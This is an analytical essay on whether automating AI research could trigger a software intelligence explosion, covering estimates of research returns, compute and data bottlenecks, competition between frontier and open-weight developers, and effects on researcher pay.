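The calculation becomes simpler once AI does all of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, imagines a developer that has fully automated its research and gets no more chips. Software here means everything except hardware: algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. If the developer makes its AI researchers twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Progress then speeds up if the next doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last.

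Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A certain number of papers doubles the researchers' efficiency. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case, and one and a half times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if ideas get much harder | Months | Papers needed if ideas get a little harder | Months |
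|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the second case, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Progress accelerates when *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, is above 1. *r* is essentially the same as the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which they put at exactly 1. Epoch AI's central estimates, which Eth and Davidson use, are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Even the estimate for image recognition has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values on both sides of 1.

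Eth and Davidson's best guess from this evidence is that *r* is between 1 and 4. They go above most of the estimates because those leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and either is large enough to move *r* from one side of 1 to the other. Their conclusion that acceleration from software alone is "at least decently likely" is about as strong as this evidence allows.

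Chan and colleagues cite later estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

Full automation would also bring a large initial jump in research labor, whatever the value of *r*. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI matches expert researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, one frontier developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such a firm employs today. Eth and Davidson note that the first such systems might be far more expensive to run, which would make the jump smaller until efficiency improved. But even with *r* at 0.7, where progress gradually slows, software could improve about thirtyfold in the first year if the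 first doubling took a month.

### What could break the loop

Most of a developer's research compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experimental work. A million new AI researchers would have to share that compute. Better algorithms help by reducing the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can often use small models to predict how a large one will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

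Some ideas only work at large scale, so small experiments may miss them. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Economists' attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace extra chips in AI research have been inconclusive.

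The gains from better algorithms may also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that recent algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. They describe an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. They also give a good reason not to extrapolate too much from the past. Developers were buying more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make use of them. A firm stuck with its existing chips would look for different algorithms.

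Human judgement could limit the pace of research, as Amdahl's law describes. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Jones of 1995, shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. But AI can take over more of the human work. Once that work sets the pace, each new model that automates half of what remains makes projects about twice as fast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. They don't establish that it will, and automation would have to extend to choosing research problems, where the evidence of AI's ability is weakest.

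Having more AI researchers might not help much. A thousand researchers can't do a thousand times the work of one if each step depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models leave out this limit. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a hundred of them or a hundred million. The paper argues that automation would probably still produce a technological explosion, but that it might take longer.

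A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues gives some idea of how quickly extra AI effort can stop producing gains. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. People who had worked on it estimated that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements for less, but largely stopped finding more after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to quickly picking the apples that are easy to reach. The result comes from a single run on one heavily optimised program, so it is weak evidence about a whole research department, but it fits with the tests in which agents mostly recombined known ideas.

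A shortage of data would weaken a different part of the loop, the step from better algorithms to more capable models. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. AI research is less exposed to a data shortage than most fields, because an agent can change a training program, run it and learn from the score, while in biology it would have to wait for cells to grow.

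Some parts of a training system also have little room left for improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, researchers can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues show how such limits could cause a temporary spurt of growth. Suppose training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI can only improve one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, and even infinite efficiency in that step would only double the efficiency of the whole. Progress would look like the start of an acceleration for a while, then level off. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, since AI is very likely to be better at some parts of model training than at others.

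Training takes time as well, currently about three months or more for a frontier model. Ord shows that progress can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. He also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, a possibility that the usual equations leave out. These results make the most extreme predictions less likely, but progress could still be very fast. A new generation every three months would mean only four improvements in a year, but if they were tenfold, hundredfold, thousandfold and ten-thousandfold, AI would be ten billion times better by the end of the year.

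Developers could also use efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a firm could split a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency between a model ten times larger in effective terms and a training run a third as long. Improvements made after the main training run take even less time.

Finally, the loop could work but improve only the skills it needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for acceleration includes only the narrow ones, so a developer's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its models got little better at running a company or managing a clinical trial. Broad capabilities might soon catch up, though, because a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns any task from a few examples. In CSET's report,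 some experts thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at many other things, while others expected each new field to need its own costly data and slow trial and error.

### More chips and more money

In practice, a developer could add chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the software loop from two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which then run better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The table shows Forethought's rough guesses at the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

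| Loop | What AI would have to automate | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months, to refit factories and make the chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories | Years, to build the factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

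The slower loops are more likely to keep speeding up because the evidence of high returns is stronger for hardware. Each doubling of research on computer hardware has historically produced about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. Part of that came from better equipment, and Forethought expects a smaller return from extra thinking alone. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots would make the loop accelerate, if raw materials didn't run short. The three loops together have about a 90% chance of accelerating. By design, these figures exclude regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow things down.

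Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and developers can record how their own staff do it. Chip designers work at other companies, and much of what they know passes from person to person. This matters for competition because a software loop could run inside one company, while the other loops would need the cooperation of much of the semiconductor industry.

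Money connects the loops, because better AI earns more and the earnings pay for more chips, data and research. Davidson and colleagues model research in several sectors, where progress in one makes the others more productive and higher output pays for further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and only 5% of research elsewhere, and growth goes to infinity within six years. This suggests that growth might keep accelerating even if AI could do nearly all of a software researcher's job but very little of a chip designer's.

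Extra revenue can make a loop accelerate when it wouldn't by itself. In the version of the model that includes the economy, Cunningham and colleagues divide the strength of the core loop by one minus the self-feedback elasticity. For the weaker loop in the earlier example, that gives 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, which is below the 1 needed for acceleration. If spending extra revenue on chips and data added the remaining third, the loop would accelerate.

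Cunningham and colleagues note that such a loop already operates within AI firms, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. But these firms' budgets come largely from investors, so the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns. Local opposition can also obstruct the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A loop that relies on new chips could not continue without those data centres, though a software loop could.

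### Why experts read the same evidence differently

In July 2025 CSET brought together researchers from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society to discuss where automation was heading. Those with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, and the other expected slower progress that would level off before AI matched people in some important areas. The two groups often talked past each other because they made different assumptions about how research works.

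CSET's report describes four scenarios. In two of them, AI automates more and more of the work, and progress either explodes or fizzles out depending on how high the returns are. In the third, automation stops at tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks limit the pace of research. The fourth is an "expanding pie", where research keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress might still be very fast, with people central to it. The elasticities in Cunningham and colleagues' model would look much the same in all four scenarios for a while, because a bottleneck doesn't show up in the data until research reaches it.

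Each side can therefore explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this to show that the models lacked general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools, which developers would soon fix. Those who expected fast progress also took the growing share of automated tasks as a sign that the rest would follow. Those who expected slow progress replied that AI was doing the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only meant that progress would stall sooner.

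The agents whose papers the NeurIPS-style reviewers rejected in 2026 managed the engineering but lacked judgement. This result fits both explanations equally well, since judgement may be the next skill AI acquires or the point where progress stops. Another test of the same kind won't settle which is right, but a series might, if agents built on successive models kept failing for lack of judgement while their other skills improved.

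Despite their disagreement, participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for now, and most expected developers to use AI more and more in their research. The following month, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

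## Would the leading firm pull away, or would rivals catch up?

When AI progress speeds up, the same lead in months gives the leading firm a larger lead in capability. A firm is six months ahead if it had a model as good as its rival's latest one six months ago. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's current model is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every two months, the same six months contain three doublings, so the leader's model is eight times as capable.

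Two developers with the same chips, staff and methods would follow the same path, with the later one always the same number of months behind. But the gap in their capabilities would change. In both of the invented loops from the previous section, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, so a leader with a six-month head start is twice as efficient as its rival when the rival starts. After ten doublings, that advantage has shrunk to about 1.2 times in the weaker loop, where progress slows, and grown to about 3.5 times in the stronger one, where progress accelerates. Actual developers differ in their chips and methods, so the lead in time can change too.

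### Why the leader might pull away

Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and its developer uses it in-house for six weeks before rivals can buy it. The developer does twelve weeks' worth of research in that time, while its rivals do six. If it repeats this with every new model, and rivals learn nothing from the results, the gains add up.

A six-week lag between a firm's first internal use of a model and its launch is realistic. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and that the company launched it on 7 April. (The staff may have started with a slightly different version.) This lag doesn't matter very much yet, because the length of the tasks that models can finish grows only about 1.3 times in six weeks. If that length doubled every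 two weeks, the model available to outsiders could finish tasks only an eighth as long as the firm's internal model could, and rivals trying to hold one another to a slower pace would be relying on old evidence.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer about what a company would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected the company to keep it in-house, four expected a public release, and six thought the decision would depend on things like the company's culture or government intervention.

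The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that a release would speed up the company's competitors. In another ten, participants mentioned the shortage of chips, since computing power that serves customers can't do research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling the computing to customers would be a poor use of it. But participants in ten interviews also mentioned the need for money. A startup founder said that the big developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that investors want to see revenue growth.

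These interviews are better evidence about the reasons than about the numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and recruited ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and personal contacts. Developers have also continued to sell very strong models since the interviews. One participant predicted that companies would keep their largest models to themselves and sell smaller ones trained to imitate them. scaling01 suspects that Claude Fable 5 is a smaller model trained to imitate Mythos Preview. If so, customers lost little, because Fable 5 scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Mythos Preview scores an estimated 161.

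Computing power could also matter more than it does now. Today, a firm with few chips can partly compensate by hiring inventive people. Once AI does most of the research, a firm with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many automated researchers and experiments. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand a developer's automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A rival with a tenth of the chips could get the same hundredfold increase, but it would start with a tenth as many automated researchers.

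Large gaps in spending on computing already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Revenue pays for more chips, and the gap in revenue is even larger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Even if Z.ai's revenue doubles in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, Anthropic's will be about 300 times as large. Investors can make up some of the difference. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January to $65 billion in mid-July. But American export controls limit how many advanced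 chips a Chinese firm can buy with the money.

### Why rivals might catch up

Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so the leader faces the hardest search. In the earlier example, where the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find was 0.6, a rival with algorithms half as efficient as the leader's would improve them about 52% faster, in percentage terms, for the same research effort. The rival also wastes less effort because the leader has already shown what is possible.

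Rivals can imitate the leader quickly even when it publishes little. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also describes a small team of academics who had limited public information but came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

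Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. This could help the leading firms as much as their rivals, because the leaders can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Some developers give away open-weight models, whose adjustable values, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Rivals can build on these models without paying for the original training. They can also buy access to a closed model and use it as a research assistant, so if the leader sells access to its best model, that model speeds up competitors' research as well as the leader's own.

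A spillover narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both learn the same technique, a leader with ten times the computing power keeps that advantage. Large developers read the academic literature and can copy from open-weight models as easily as anyone else. Some algorithms, including the transformer design behind modern language models, give larger gains in larger training runs, which helps the firms that can afford them. A follower that learned all the leader's secrets on the day of a release might still need three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

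Training on a rival's outputs, often loosely called distillation, helps firms that are behind more than it helps the leader. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The method needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to a smaller one, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude.

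Larger students keep more of the teacher's ability. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the teacher R1 scores 71.5%, while a student with 32 billion parameters (adjustable values) scores 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Students may also do well mainly on the tests their developers had in mind. In what it calls a weak guess, Epoch AI estimates that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it. A leading firm could also stop rivals from distilling its best model by keeping that model in-house.

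If computing power matters most, a leader's secret methods may not protect its lead for long. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used the training compute, release date and developer of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to predict their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance. Over the period, the compute used to train the best model grew roughly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

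Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Some developers got as much from their chips as a typical small developer would have got from 61 times as many. Results also varied widely within firms, so good methods may be hard to repeat even for the people who invented them. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power. Their data exclude reasoning models and rely on outside estimates of the compute used for many large closed models. The data also end before AI agents did much research, so they can't show whether a leader with a large automated workforce could find methods good enough to matter at the frontier.

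### How linked developers could accelerate together

Spillovers can help rivals catch up and also speed up the whole industry. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models both effects, starting with a single developer. Its reproduction number resembles the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

The reproduction number is χ*a*/σ, where *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a 1% gain could raise research productivity by 2%, half of that effect survives, and further progress gets 1.25% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 2 / 1.25, or 0.8. Each improvement leads to another 0.8 times as large, so the improvements shrink toward zero.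 If the number were above 1, they would grow. This threshold is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration. In this model, extra money or staff speeds up research without changing the reproduction number.

With several developers, Burtsev replaces the single number with a matrix, a grid that gives the effect of each developer's improvements on every developer. Suppose there are two:

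| | Improvement at A | Improvement at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on A** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Effect on B** | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Neither developer could keep accelerating alone, because 0.8 is below 1. The following example simplifies Burtsev's continuous model by treating the feedback between them as a series of rounds. If A makes an improvement of size 1, the first round produces a gain of 0.8 at A and 0.3 at B. In the second round, A gains 0.8 × 0.8 from its own first-round gain and 0.3 × 0.3 from B's, or 0.73 in total.

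| Round | Gain at A | Gain at B | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.46 | 0.06 |

The total grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, 0.8 + 0.3, and because it is above 1, the two developers accelerate together. With three such developers, it would be 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 1.4.

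The difference between A and B halves every round because it is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.3, so in this example the industry accelerates while the leader loses its advantage. The difference grows only if a developer's effect on itself exceeds its effect on its rival by more than 1. If those effects were 1.2 and 0.1, for example, the total would grow by a factor of 1.3 each round and the difference by a factor of 1.1. Whether the leader pulls away depends on both effects, so evidence that the industry is accelerating isn't enough to determine it.

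A leader might respond by sharing less. If A shared none of its improvements while still learning from B, it would protect its lead, but the largest eigenvalue would fall back to 0.8 and neither firm would keep accelerating.

Burtsev compares three imaginary industries. The table shows the number of years until the first developer reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the number of additional years until superintelligence. AGI here roughly means broad competence at economically or scientifically relevant tasks, and superintelligence is a much higher threshold on the same scale.

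| Scenario | Spillovers | Research effort | Delay before a gain helps research | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed competition between laboratories | Weak | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Global competition between blocs | Moderate, uneven | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Open, competitive industry | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |

In closed competition, the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the others start below 1, and the gaps between them gradually widen. In global competition, every bloc starts below 1, but spillovers raise the whole network's number to about 1.15. The open industry reaches superintelligence first, even though it puts in the least effort. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so the years aren't forecasts, and different choices could change the order. Nobody has yet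 measured the entries of such a matrix for actual developers.

### How far behind are rivals now?

Measurements of the gap between models are much easier to find. Most compare open-weight or Chinese models with the best closed American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and CAISI has made its own. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures ability at cyberattacks. The most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

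| Model | Date | What was compared | Time behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | General ability | 8 months | CAISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
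| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | General ability | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 177 days | Raschka |

The estimates use different tests, but they show no obvious trend. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If automated research were already helping the leaders pull away, the gap should have widened in 2026, when developers began using AI agents much more heavily.

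The gap in capability can grow even if the followers stay the same number of months behind. By METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025, so a four-month lead now represents nearly as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. The followers have also had to speed up to keep their lag from growing.

Rivals are also much closer to the leader than their computing power would suggest. If research inputs triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a firm with a tenth of the leader's inputs has about what the leader had two years ago. If it learned nothing from anyone else, its models should be roughly two years behind. This calculation is rough, but the actual gap of three to eight months is hard to explain without large spillovers.

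Part of the explanation may be that public benchmarks understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, the model scored 91.4% against 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On CAISI's private PortBench, which requires rewriting a program in a different programming language, it scored 41.7% against 80.1%. PortBench is closer to the work of an AI engineer, so the larger gap is probably more relevant to a firm that wants to automate research.

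How far behind Kimi K3 appears depends heavily on the test. When Moonshot announced the model in July, it was only about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives a lot of weight to agent and coding tasks. scaling01 put it about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark. Kimi K3 matched the best American models at writing fast code for graphics chips, which makes experiments cheaper to run.

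Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that China's Kimi K3 was rivalling the best American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later. But a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks, so Amodei may still have been right about cyber abilities.

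These backward-looking gaps all measure how long ago the frontier was at the level of the follower's latest model. A firm planning its next few years would care more about how long a follower will take to reach today's frontier. By extending current trends, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview eight and a half to 11 months after its launch, about twice the backward-looking gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also reports that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Neither estimate accounts for models that American developers are using but haven't released.

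There is less evidence about whether one frontier developer is leaving the others behind. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Anthropic gaining 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, against 14 for OpenAI. Without the estimated score for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's figure dropped to 18, so much of its apparent advantage depended on one model. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two firms followed almost the same trend. Google had fallen behind the Chinese models on that index despite having far more computing power than any Chinese developer, so chips evidently don't guarantee staying at the frontier, though they may be necessary for it.

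### Small firms and new entrants

New firms can still get close to the frontier. In July 2026 the American startup Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters (Tunguz, 2026). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier firms with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer falls behind, another can take its place, so the leaders face continuing pressure even if few challengers last.

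Small firms can also afford automated researchers. At the prices customers pay, a startup could spend about $3 million a year to give each of 20 researchers as much computing as OpenAI's median researcher used in August. Open-weight models can cost even less. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28.

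A startup can't buy experiments so easily. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent much more on experimental compute than on final training runs, even though they could copy a good deal from the leaders. A startup with few chips would do best to pursue ideas that small experiments can confirm or rule out. Mertens and colleagues found the largest gains from clever methods in this area. When small developers are included, the compute needed to reach a modest score on their benchmark fell by a factor of almost 8,000 in just over two years. A firm with such methods could sell a cheap model that is good enough for most customers, though a larger rival might copy it within months.

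The greatest danger for small firms is that the leaders stop selling their best models. Small firms would then have to do research with open-weight models that are months out of date, and the same delay would leave them further behind as progress sped up. One frontier researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought this was unlikely, because AI developers know so little about other industries that they would earn more by selling models to firms that know those industries well. This is a good reason to sell to hospitals and banks, but a weaker reason to sell to other AI developers, whose industry the leaders already understand.

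## What happens to the position of researchers and engineers?

Developers compete for researchers as well as for chips and customers, and automation can make a researcher worth much more or much less. The usual growth models can't be used to predict which, because they add up all research labour as if it were interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that such a model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

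### When automation raises pay and when it lowers it

The tasks in this model are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for too little work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements. Tadepalli uses 0.61, but 0.5 makes the arithmetic easier. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, and the firm puts its people and its AI where they help most, the formula becomes:

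research = 1 / (*a*² / AI labour + (1 − *a*)² / human labour)

Suppose a firm's 100 researchers produce 100 units of research without AI. The firm then gets AI labour equal to another 900 researchers, but the AI can do only half of the tasks. Research rises to 1 / (0.25/900 + 0.25/100), or 360 units. The table shows how much one more human researcher would add as AI learns to do more of the tasks.

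| Share of tasks AI can do | Total research | Added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 |
| Half | 360 | 3.2 |
| Three quarters | 800 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.0 |

If a unit of research is worth $1 million to a firm, the firm could afford to pay a researcher up to $1 million without AI and up to $3.2 million when AI does half of the tasks. The amount rises because researchers can then concentrate on the other half, which limits how much research gets done. Whether they receive the extra money depends on whether other firms are bidding for them.

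Once AI can do every task, another researcher adds the same value as another AI worker. If that AI worker costs $400,000 a year to run, the firm has no reason to pay a person more than that, even if the work is still worth $1 million. If the running cost halves, the firm would pay a person at most $200,000.

The premium in this example disappears when AI can do 90% of the tasks, because AI labour is then spread across so many tasks that the human ones are no longer the scarce ones. With ten times as much AI labour, one more researcher would add about 28 units at that 90% point. Researchers therefore become more valuable as AI labour becomes more plentiful. They also become more valuable at first as AI can do more kinds of tasks, but past a certain point their value falls. Tadepalli's central estimates imply that, on a fixed stock of chips, the human share of tasks is shrinking slightly faster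 than AI labour is growing, which would eventually end the premium. However, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out the opposite, and developers keep buying chips, which adds more AI labour.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the argument to the whole economy. Wages end up tied to the cost of the computing that could replace each worker. They stay above zero because chips that do one job can't do another at the same time. Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI, but workers with a particular skill could still lose a lot. If algorithms hold automation back, these workers' pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do. If a shortage of chips holds it back, their pay adjusts gradually. Frontier developers are short of chips, so their researchers may get some warning.

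Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used for experiments. If chips for experiments are the scarcest input, another researcher adds little, whether human or AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the firms used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, meaning that chips can easily replace people. But experiments also got bigger as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for that, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that neither can replace the other. They had only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the data can't settle which result is right.

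### Senior researchers

The pay of top researchers suggests that developers consider judgement very scarce. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and over $30 million for a superstar at a frontier developer, more than ten times what most of the superstar's colleagues earn. Large computing budgets help explain such high pay. A researcher whose choices make a $1 billion research programme 5% more efficient saves $50 million, while the same skill would save $50,000 on a $1 million programme.

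The commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that a top researcher's pay also depends on what the employer would lose if a rival hired that researcher instead. In this account, employers pay a premium for work on the current bottleneck, so a researcher's pay could fall if the bottleneck moved, even if their skill did not decline. The most famous figure, a $100 million signing bonus from Meta in 2025, is disputed. Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus.

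Company accounts are more reliable than rumours about offers. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says average pay at OpenAI's British company rose from £1.1 million in 2024 to £2.3 million in 2025. The average covers 110 employees, including sales and policy staff, and researchers earn the most. About two thirds of the total was in shares, so it reflects investors' enthusiasm for OpenAI as well as demand for its staff. Most of this pay predates the heavy use of AI agents in 2026. The rise fits the early stage of the model, when people are the bottleneck, but a boom in AI investment would have raised pay even without automation.

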